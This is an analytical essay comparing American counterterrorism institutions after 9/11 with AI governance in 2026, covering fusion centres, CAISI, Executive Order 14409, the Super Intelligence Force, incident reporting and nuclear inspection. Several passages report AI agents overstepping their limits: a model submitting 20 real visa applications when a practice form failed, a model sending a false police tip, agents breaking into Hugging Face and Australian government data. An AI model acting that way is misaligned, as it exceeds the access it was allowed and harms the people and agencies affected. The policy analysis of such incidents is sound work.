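A Senate subcommittee strongly criticised these centres in a 2012 report. Its investigators read 13 months of reports that federal staff at the centres had drafted for Washington. The Department of Homeland Security had cancelled nearly a third of them, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken privacy rules. Of the 386 unclassified reports it published, only 94 had any connection with terrorism. The investigators found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt a plot. They also found that a centre in San Diego had bought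 55 flat-screen televisions for "open-source monitoring", which officials there said meant watching the news. The department could not say what the centres had cost, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

The department replied that the inquiry used old data and overlooked the information that federal agencies sent to local police through the centres. This objection is fair, and the investigators acknowledged that many centres helped with ordinary crime and disasters. But Congress had funded the centres mainly to find terrorists, and a coordinating office is of little use if its members have no important information to share.

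### Credit for the years without another 9/11

Bruce Hoffman told the House Intelligence Committee that the absence of another attack like 9/11 was a "towering achievement" and proof of how important the 9/11 Commission's recommendations had been, according to IANS's *25 years after 9/11 attacks, lawmakers warn US security framework is ‘fraying’*. The Washington Institute's *9/11 Led to an Explosion of Counterterrorism Expertise. Are We Squandering It?* gives much of the credit to what officials learned about how jihadist groups recruit, raise money and plan. The 25 years without a similar attack are weaker evidence for these explanations than they seem, though both are plausible.

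Suppose that without the new agencies the chance of an attack on the scale of 9/11 would have been 2% a year, and that the agencies halved it. The chance of going 25 years without such an attack would rise from 60% to 78%, making it only 1.3 times as likely as if the agencies had done nothing. If the yearly chance would otherwise have been 10%, halving it would raise the chance of 25 years without an attack from 7% to 28%, and the same record would be much stronger evidence that the agencies worked. People therefore can't use the record to settle whether the agencies worked unless they first agree on how dangerous those years would have been without them.

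Security also changed in many other ways after 9/11. American forces drove al-Qaeda out of its Afghan bases, airlines reinforced their cockpit doors, and passengers stopped assuming that a hijacker would let them go. Passengers and crew overpowered a man with a bomb in his shoe in 2001 and another bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009. Street vendors noticed a car bomb in Times Square in 2010.

Individual plots are better evidence of whether agencies share information. In September 2009 American intelligence intercepted an email in which Najibullah Zazi, an airport shuttle driver in Colorado, asked an al-Qaeda contact about making explosives. The FBI learned of it in time to follow him to New York, where he was planning to bomb the subway. In 2001, this kind of handover from agencies that monitor foreigners to domestic ones had gone wrong. The Zazi case shows that sharing had improved, but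 not how much any one agency contributed.

### How the capacity fades

Hoffman also told the committee that the post-9/11 framework was "fraying, being dismantled, or falling into disrepair". According to the Washington Institute, specialised units have shrunk or shifted their focus to China and Russia, the officials who lived through 9/11 are retiring, and their successors have joined a government in which jihadism seems peripheral. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would cut her office's staff by more than 40%.

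The Washington Institute compares this with the government's decision to let its experts on the Soviet Union go after the Cold War. They were hard to replace when Russia became aggressive again, though the Institute doesn't claim they could have prevented the invasion of Ukraine. Some decline is also reasonable, since a government should move some analysts to other work if the threat from al-Qaeda has fallen. John Mueller would say it should have done so years ago. The difficulty is that a government can quickly close an office whose staff may have taken 20 years to learn what they know.

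Legal powers can lapse as well. Another witness at the hearing, the lawyer Jamil Jaffer, asked Congress to make permanent Section 702, a surveillance power that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. He thinks the repeated fights over renewing it weaken national security. Civil liberties groups value the expiry date because it forces Congress to review regularly a power that also sweeps up Americans' messages.

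### CAISI and the plan to enlarge it

American AI policy has changed direction faster than counterterrorism policy ever did. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety less than 15 months after it was issued. The government's technical office for AI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names since 2023. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

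The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities with their developers' consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but left out other leading companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In 2026 CAISI announced new agreements but soon had to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its order on AI, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*.

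The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes expanding this office into "CAISI+". By law, its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. The director of the National Counterterrorism Center has never had such a direct role in a crisis. CAISI+ would employ 80–150 technical staff, and the Government Accountability Office would review its work after three years. According to research the Federation cites, CAISI+'s secure computers would need only a few hundred specialised chips, whereas Meta trained one of its models on 16,000.

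The memo recommends that the White House study which further powers CAISI+ may need, including the power to demand documents about an incident, as the National Transportation Safety Board can after a plane crash. The memo's goal was for CAISI+ to reach full capacity by early 2027, but CAISI+ is still a proposal.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of essential services (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The clearinghouse finds software flaws, confirms they are real and helps distribute repairs. In mid-July the White House fulfilled the order by launching a group to share information about such flaws and coordinate responses (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination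 Group, White House Says*, 2026). The group is called Gold Eagle (ICT Business, *US Launches AI Threat Coordination Group*). The Treasury has relevant experience for the lead role, since one of its offices already shares information about cyber threats with banks and coordinates responses to incidents (Horizon Launchpad, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*).

The order also created a voluntary scheme for examining new models. Agencies had 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. By its terms, the order does not authorise requiring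 a licence or official permission to release a model.

Because the test measures only cyber abilities, a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer could also decline to take part, the definition could turn out too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. It was unclear who would pay for the clearinghouse, since the order relied on existing budgets and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it.

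The finished scheme is hard for outsiders to assess because the White House planned not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even companies that had seen a draft were essentially relying on memory. It also reported that the scheme had no process for telling the public about incidents involving models not yet on the market. The attack on Hugging Face involved such a model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

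On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. It would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its chair is Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence, whose post Congress created because of 9/11. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, which gives it the high-level access that advocates of the terrorism comparison want.

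The Super Intelligence Force has modest powers. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes a panel with 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government. The panel will also review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and suggest improvements that existing law allows. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, so the 120 days end on 12 February 2027. At that meeting it also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but did not discuss any new laws or rules.

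On 12 November the Force discussed progress on national standards for reporting incidents. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by the end of 2026, and to aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

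Trump also wants the Force to keep America ahead in AI, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". The National Counterterrorism Center never had to promote what it monitored. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a separate body, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened safety. The Force could still help settle disputes between departments, but its leaders will have to weigh warnings about American companies while also being expected to help those companies stay ahead.

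| Task | Body for terrorism | Counterpart for AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agencies | Director of National Intelligence | Super Intelligence Force | Exists; report due in February 2027 |
| Combining and analysing information | National Counterterrorism Center | A federal centre for AI risk information, such as CAISI+ or Easterly's council | Proposed |
| Testing the technology | No close equivalent | CAISSI | Exists; depends on developers' consent |
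| Protecting essential services | Department of Homeland Security | Gold Eagle | Exists; deals with software flaws |
| Planning for emergencies | Department of Homeland Security | NIST guidance on AI incidents | Partly published |
| Collecting reports from outside the federal government | Fusion centres | Incident reports from AI companies | Exists in voluntary form; standards in preparation |
| Passing on intelligence about terrorists | Fusion centres | Briefings for AI laboratories | Proposed |

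### Reporting incidents and near misses

Aviation and nuclear power both have systems for reporting near misses, and both industries had a bad accident after someone else had narrowly avoided the same one. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same in the same place. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a reliable way to warn those at other airlines.

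In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to give operators better instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made much the same mistake and part of the core melted.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Nuclear plant operators must report serious events to their regulator within hours. They also share lessons through an institute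 the industry founded after Three Mile Island, when companies could see that one operator's accident might shut them all down.

For AI, the main federal document so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents, including monitoring them, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits set by its operator. The definition excludes cases in which a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving.

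In one recent example, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), Hoefer notes that the federal guidance also covers near misses, which can reveal a recurring weakness before it causes an accident. A collection of such reports might also show that some alarming behaviour rarely leads to harm, which would help officials decide which warnings to ignore.

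Emergency plans are at an earlier stage. The administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), calls for adding AI failures to existing plans for public and private bodies. NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that an AI agent could do damage faster than people could respond. NIST now plans to revise its main guide to handling computer incidents and may hold tabletop exercises, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The guide deals mainly with companies' own computers, but a hospital whose systems had failed would also need to know whom to call and how to treat patients without those systems.

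### When companies hold the information

A president can order government agencies to share what they know, but can't order a company to share its private records unless the law allows it. An AI fusion centre would lose value quickly if companies withheld information. If a danger becomes clear only when analysts combine reports from two companies, and each company independently reports half of what it finds, the analysts will see both reports only a quarter of the time. If it takes reports from three companies, they will see all three only an eighth of the time.

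Counterterrorism has some experience with collecting information held by private companies. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and they risk large fines if they don't. In return, the law protects them from lawsuits over the reports. The Treasury received about 4.6 million reports in 2023, but many bankers file on weak evidence because missing a real case is riskier for them than sending a useless report. A compulsory reporting system for AI could overwhelm its analysts with weak reports in the same way.

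After the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force called the disclosure of incidents a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But it named no penalty for companies that fail to comply, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). The administration has other ways to put pressure on a company, and it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. A developer that fears such treatment may cooperate, but it may also be less frank about what its next model can do.

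A firmer California law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and sets fines of up to $1 million for a violation. It counts loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so it is unclear whether it would have applied to the visa applications or the attack on Hugging Face. Australia may go further. After an OpenAI agent gained access to government data there, the government agreed to consider compulsory reporting within fixed periods, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

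A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident. In the Australian case, the agent got in during June, OpenAI found out in August, and it told the government in mid-September. A deadline might have removed the delay between OpenAI finding out and telling the government. But in another incident Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. Preventing that kind of delay would mean requiring companies to monitor their agents and having someone check that they do. The accord's outside auditors could perhaps do the checking, if they get enough access.

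Companies also have reason not to report incidents. A candid report records what went wrong, who knew and when, which helps safety engineers but also plaintiffs and prosecutors. The Force's leaders have warned that they will not tolerate delayed notification, and the department's main contact with the Force is a new Department of Justice task force that coordinates prosecutions involving AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Pilots distrusted the FAA's first scheme for a similar reason. A body with no power to punish, such as CAISSI, could receive near-miss reports and remove the companies' names, while serious incidents would go to officials who can act. But there are so few leading developers that people in the industry might still easily guess whose model was involved.

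The Force discussed at its November meeting how to let operators of essential services report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was then due to expire in December. CNA also reports that AI firms disclosed several agent breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Voluntary reporting is therefore likely to miss the companies with the weakest monitoring and those with the most to hide. An analyst who receives no reports from a developer can't tell whether it had no incidents, failed to notice them or chose not to report them.

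The government also needs to share information with the companies. The FBI may know that an extremist group is looking for a particular poison, while only the developer can see that someone is asking its chatbot about it. This intelligence would help the developer decide which conversations to examine more closely. The government would have to give it to a few employees with security clearances. If the government told a company which users to search, American courts might treat the company as a government agent and require a warrant.

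Technology companies already share digital fingerprints of terrorist videos through an industry forum founded in 2017. The fingerprints work because a computer can recognise another copy of the same video. A list of forbidden questions would be less useful to an AI laboratory than general descriptions of what terrorists are trying to learn, because people can ask for help with a poison in countless ways. Neither the list nor the descriptions would help against a group running an open-weight model on its own computer.

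## How attacks and near misses change policy

After a summer of AI incidents, the American government still relies mainly on companies to report and correct their own failures. Some people who want stricter rules expect this to continue until AI causes a disaster, and a few have said they hope for a small one soon. They claim that serious governance will come only after a disaster and that a disaster would produce good governance, and these two claims need separate evidence.

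Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a version of the first claim in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House. They argue that binding international rules are nearly impossible at present because the United States, which hosts many of the largest AI companies, sees no reason to limit them by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. A crisis could change this by making inaction damaging, shortening the time for decisions and weakening those who can block them.

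Governments do not always wait for a disaster before they act. They signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without a disaster in either place. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California passed its law on advanced models in 2025. It is more plausible that binding international limits on the most advanced AI would require a disaster first, because governments would have to give up something they badly want. Even then, waiting is risky because the first serious accident could be the catastrophe that the limits were meant to prevent.

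Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises often produce some kind of governance, but have not reliably produced good governance. American policy after 9/11 shows why.

### What 9/11 made possible

On 14 September 2001, Congress authorised the president to use force against those he determined had planned, committed or aided the attacks, or had harboured the people responsible. Only one member, Barbara Lee of California, voted against it. The Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers of search and surveillance, became law on 26 October with one senator opposed. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a narrower bill, but House leaders replaced it on the morning of the vote with one closer to what the administration wanted.

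Some of the new measures dealt with the causes of the attack. In August 2001, FBI headquarters had kept a criminal investigator out of the search for the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar because it misunderstood the rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases. The Patriot Act loosened those rules. Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors, and the invasion of Afghanistan deprived al-Qaeda of its bases.

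Other measures were older ideas. The Justice Department had asked for wider wiretapping powers in the 1990s, and Congress had refused some of them. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed in response to a terrorist attack, also gave federal agents nationwide authority to search a home and tell the occupant later, in any kind of criminal case. In the 2013 fiscal year, agents made 11,129 requests involving such searches. Of these, 51 concerned terrorism and most concerned drugs, though the searches may be useful in drug cases too.

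The White House first wanted the authorisation of force to include authority to prevent future terrorism in general. Congress took that out, but presidents later recovered much of it by reading the remaining text broadly. The Bush administration cited the authorisation to justify holding prisoners at Guantánamo Bay without trial and listening to some of Americans' international calls without warrants. In 2014 President Obama cited it for the war against the Islamic State, which was by then fighting al-Qaeda. By 2016 the Congressional Research Service had counted 37 times that presidents had relied on it, for actions in 14 countries.

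The response to the attacks began to harm civil liberties within weeks. The government detained 762 foreigners on immigration charges during its investigation, and the Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI took an average of 80 days to clear them. The surveillance lasted much longer. President Bush secretly authorised the warrantless eavesdropping in October 2001, *The New York Times* exposed it in 2005, and in 2008 Congress put a modified form of it into law as Section 702.

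Congress had tried to keep some of the new powers temporary. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It renewed Section 215, which let the FBI demand business records, only temporarily. That year a secret court accepted Section 215 as a basis for collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned this only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. The following year a federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let Section 215 lapse in 2020.

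Expiry dates on emergency powers did some good, but slowly. They force legislators to vote again, though the vote is a check only if legislators and the public know how agencies have used those powers. This need for disclosure is a problem for any emergency AI law that relies on classified tests.

### Iraq and the advantage of a ready plan

The Iraq War had much less to do with the 9/11 attacks than the Patriot Act did. In January 1998, a group of foreign policy hawks urged President Clinton in a letter to remove Saddam Hussein. Two of them, Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, were running the Pentagon by 2001. On the afternoon of 9/11, according to an aide's notes, Rumsfeld wanted to know whether the evidence was good enough to hit Saddam as well as bin Laden. The White House asked Richard Clarke to look for an Iraqi connection, and his counterterrorism office found no compelling case. The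 United States still invaded Iraq in March 2003. In a *Washington Post* poll that August, 69% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that Saddam had been personally involved in 9/11.

In *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2025) warns that an AI disaster could lead to extreme measures only loosely related to what went wrong. He writes that no faction dominated the Bush administration before the September 11 attacks. Vice President Cheney and Rumsfeld wanted to use American power to topple hostile regimes, the State Department was cautious, and others cared mostly about Russia and China or about domestic policy. The attacks seemed to confirm the hawks' general view of the world, which gave them the upper hand, and they used it for a war they already favoured but the public had not been demanding. Similarly, a terrible case of AI misuse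 might empower people whose main worry is that AI will take over, and they might then choose bad policies or carry out good ones badly.

He says he is not an expert on the war, and one case can't show how often this happens. The United States has fought many wars without an attack like 9/11 to prompt them, and some historians give more weight to oil or to disputes left unresolved by the 1991 Gulf War. The analogy also works better for misuse than for accidents. Al-Qaeda was an enemy, and anger at one enemy was easy to direct at another. If an AI system accidentally caused a blackout, the aftermath might be more like the aftermath of a bridge collapse, with inquiries and lawsuits.

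Still, his argument doesn't depend on the details of Iraq. Officials under pressure have little time to design a policy, so they choose from those that have already been proposed. For AI, these include licences for developers, a ban on open-weight models, tighter limits on chip exports and a government takeover of the leading laboratories. If terrorists stole a closed model and used it in an attack, opponents of open-weight models would have a bill ready while the public was frightened, even though the bill would do nothing to prevent theft.

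### When warning shots led to treaties

A plan written in advance can also be the right one. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the IAEA drew up voluntary guidelines for countries to warn their neighbours of a radiation release and help one another in an emergency. The guidelines had little effect at first. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. This exposed an obvious gap in the rules. Governments could use the guidelines as a starting text, and both sides in the Cold War already belonged to the IAEA. By the end of September, they had opened two binding conventions for signature, one on early notification and one on assistance.

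| Event | International body already in place | Did the harm cross borders? | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | IAEA | No | Voluntary guidelines and safety reviews |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | UN Environment Programme | Yes, worldwide | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA | Yes | Two conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | IAEA | Little | Non-binding action plan |
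| Covid-19, 2020 | World Health Organization | Yes, worldwide | Pandemic agreement in 2025, without enforcement powers or the United States |

These histories suggest five conditions that make an agreement more likely: a trusted body with technical expertise, a clear cause, harm in several countries, governments with aligned interests, and a ready remedy. Most of these were present for the ozone treaty. Diplomats had been working on the problem for years, and DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals responsible, expected to sell substitutes. Fewer were present during Covid-19, when governments disagreed about where the virus came from and rich countries bought up vaccines for their own citizens.

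Five familiar cases can't establish this rule. Every event in the table had an international body in place beforehand, including those that produced no treaty, so the table can't show how much difference such a body makes. A clear cause is also not always necessary. Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about whether the chemicals had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. And after a treaty succeeds, it is easy to decide that governments' interests must have been aligned.

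With those reservations, AI looks badly placed. No international organisation has the standing on AI that the IAEA had on reactors in 1986, and the United States and China are rivals in the technology itself. It could also be hard to agree on the cause of an accident. If an AI system crashed a stock market, investigators would have to decide whether to blame the model, the bank that used it, a hacker or some combination, and those held responsible could dispute the finding.

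### Preparing for the aftermath

Wilkinson and colleagues cite earlier crises that changed policy, including the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules on banks' capital, and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, after which governments strengthened their national cyber authorities. They want governments to prepare now for an AI crisis, and recommend draft treaties that diplomats could quickly adapt, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. They would also give public AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis, fund technical means of shutting models down, and set up back channels between rival governments like the Cold War hotline.

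The red lines are the hardest part because governments would have to agree on them before a crisis, and Wilkinson and colleagues think governments can hardly agree on anything binding that early. Drafts and hotlines are more realistic. A government can help write a treaty without promising to sign it, much as the IAEA's members did with their guidelines.

The 1986 conventions after Chernobyl and the invasion of Iraq both drew on plans that people had made before the event, but only the conventions dealt with what had just gone wrong. People preparing for an AI crisis would therefore do well to write separate plans for different causes and to say in advance which kind of event would justify each. Critics could then point out when someone was using the wrong plan.

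After 9/11, insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies, so in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares very large losses. The act was meant to last three years, but Congress has kept extending it. The Treasury later added an annual exercise in which insurers estimate the losses from a detailed attack scenario (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

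Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. The existing programme costs only $4–7 million a year, and repeating the exercise makes officials and insurers think about countermeasures before they need them. They also argue that it would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters, but this doesn't follow, because in the exercise they describe, insurers estimate how much a scenario would cost, not how likely it is. The results would help estimate the size of the loss in the break-even calculation but leave the probability as uncertain as before.

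### What governments did in 2026

By early December 2026, no AI incident had come close to Hiroshima or 9/11. The Hiroshima bomb killed tens of thousands of people in a day, and the cause was beyond doubt. The AI incidents that drew the most attention in 2026 were computer break-ins by agents being tested, and they caused no known deaths. They are therefore a fair test of how much governments will do about a danger that has so far done limited harm.

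The main response in Washington was the accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, about ten weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The Patriot Act took a little over six weeks, so the government was not much slower in 2026. In December, besides the planned audits and board reviews, the companies promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reports. But the accord is voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The vice president said at the time that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,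 Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding.

Congress did less. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a bill in mid-September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Trump had been trying to stop states from regulating AI since before the summer's incidents, so this provision resembles the ideas in the Patriot Act that predated 9/11. Supporters can reasonably argue that companies need one national standard, but nothing about the Hugging Face attack suggested that state laws were the problem. The power to block releases wouldn't have prevented the attack by itself, because the attack happened during an internal test. On the morning of the accord,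 Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled.

Voters then gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined AI with data centres, we can't tell how many of those voters were worried about AI escaping control and how many about their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, which may be sensible but don't address the summer's incidents.

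Congress might act first on yet another subject, chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset strengthened a bipartisan push for tighter limits on these exports. People had been arguing for such limits for years, and the scandal did more to advance them that month than any AI accident had.

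Incoming committee chairs have promised investigations of AI companies. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee to bring the work together, while Republican Ted Cruz opposes that committee but hopes both parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Some incoming chairs have lobbied against a House select panel to protect their jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues note. Congress was similarly reluctant to consolidate oversight after 9/11, when it left dozens of committees overseeing the Department of Homeland Security. Lau and colleagues think states may act faster, as California did before any of the incidents. Abroad, Australia has agreed only to consider compulsory reporting.

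The record on US federal law so far fits the first claim fairly well. Harmless incidents led to promises, draft bills and new interest in the subject, but no binding federal rules on the safety of advanced models. However, five months is a short time to judge by, and the new Congress had not yet met.

### The ground stop of 13 November

One event that autumn did invite comparison with 9/11. On 13 November the FAA halted nearly all departing flights in the United States for almost five hours. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports that it was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks and that airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days. Microsoft's email and messaging services failed at about the same time, and some people suspected a cyberattack.

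Others blamed AI indirectly. AI tools were finding software flaws so quickly that companies and agencies had to rush out repairs, and a rushed repair can break something else. Senator Mark Warner thought this had caused the recent outages, according to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. In early December, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026) gave much the same explanation and cited the FAA as one example.

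The FAA reported no sign of a cyberattack in the ground stop, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a technician from the contractor L3Harris had been installing a router in Arkansas without realising that the fibre-optic line was faulty. The installation set off a flood of signals that overwhelmed the network, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, and neither explanation involves AI. Microsoft traced its own outage to a software defect introduced in July and ruled out hackers and AI agents, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft Issues ‘Code Red’ After Global Outage Exposes Software Security Weaknesses*.

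Transportation officials quickly cited the ground stop as a reason to fund their existing plan to modernise air traffic control, for which they want $50 billion. The plan at least concerned the equipment that had failed. But the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that L3Harris had refused to hand over the logs needed to find out exactly why it failed, and that he couldn't get them because the company owned them. After an AI accident, investigators would also need the developer's logs. Without a law or contract giving investigators access, politicians might have to choose a response before anyone outside the company knew the cause.

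## The Nonproliferation Treaty, inspection and an agency for AI

Nearly every government has agreed to give the IAEA access to the records of its civilian nuclear plants. People who propose an international agency for AI usually want its inspectors to have similar rights. Governments granted the IAEA its inspection rights as part of a bargain, and an AI agency would need its own bargain.

### What each side promised

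The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. These five states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them, and accepts IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its civilian programme.

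In return, members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology promise to help the others use it. All members, including the five, also promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

The bargain is lopsided because countries without nuclear weapons renounce them at once and accept inspections, while the nuclear-armed members' promise to disarm has no deadline and no inspectors. Any member may leave at three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A country can therefore legally learn to enrich uranium while it is a member and then withdraw. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

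### How the inspectors work

A member begins by declaring its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors then audit the material much as accountants audit cash, by calculating for each period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Measurement errors can make the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material differ even when nobody has taken any. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. A large plant that extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel, and measures it to within 1%, could be off by 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also use tamper-proof seals and cameras, which can show that someone has opened a store even if the accounts balance. The IAEA says its inspectors may also audit operating records and take environmental samples, and that it can carry out a special inspection when a government's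 explanations are inadequate.

For decades, routine inspections covered only agreed points in places where a government had declared nuclear material. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

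According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA tried to close this gap in 1997 by adopting the Additional Protocol. Countries that join this voluntary agreement report on everything from their uranium mines to their research, and they let inspectors visit places they have not declared. Inspectors can usually enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already inspecting there. A cloth wiped over a surface may pick up particles that show someone has enriched uranium nearby. The protocol was in force in 138 countries at the end of 2021.

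The IAEA has little power to punish a country that cheats. Its 35-member Board of Governors can report the country to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear states has a veto.

### North Korea and Iran

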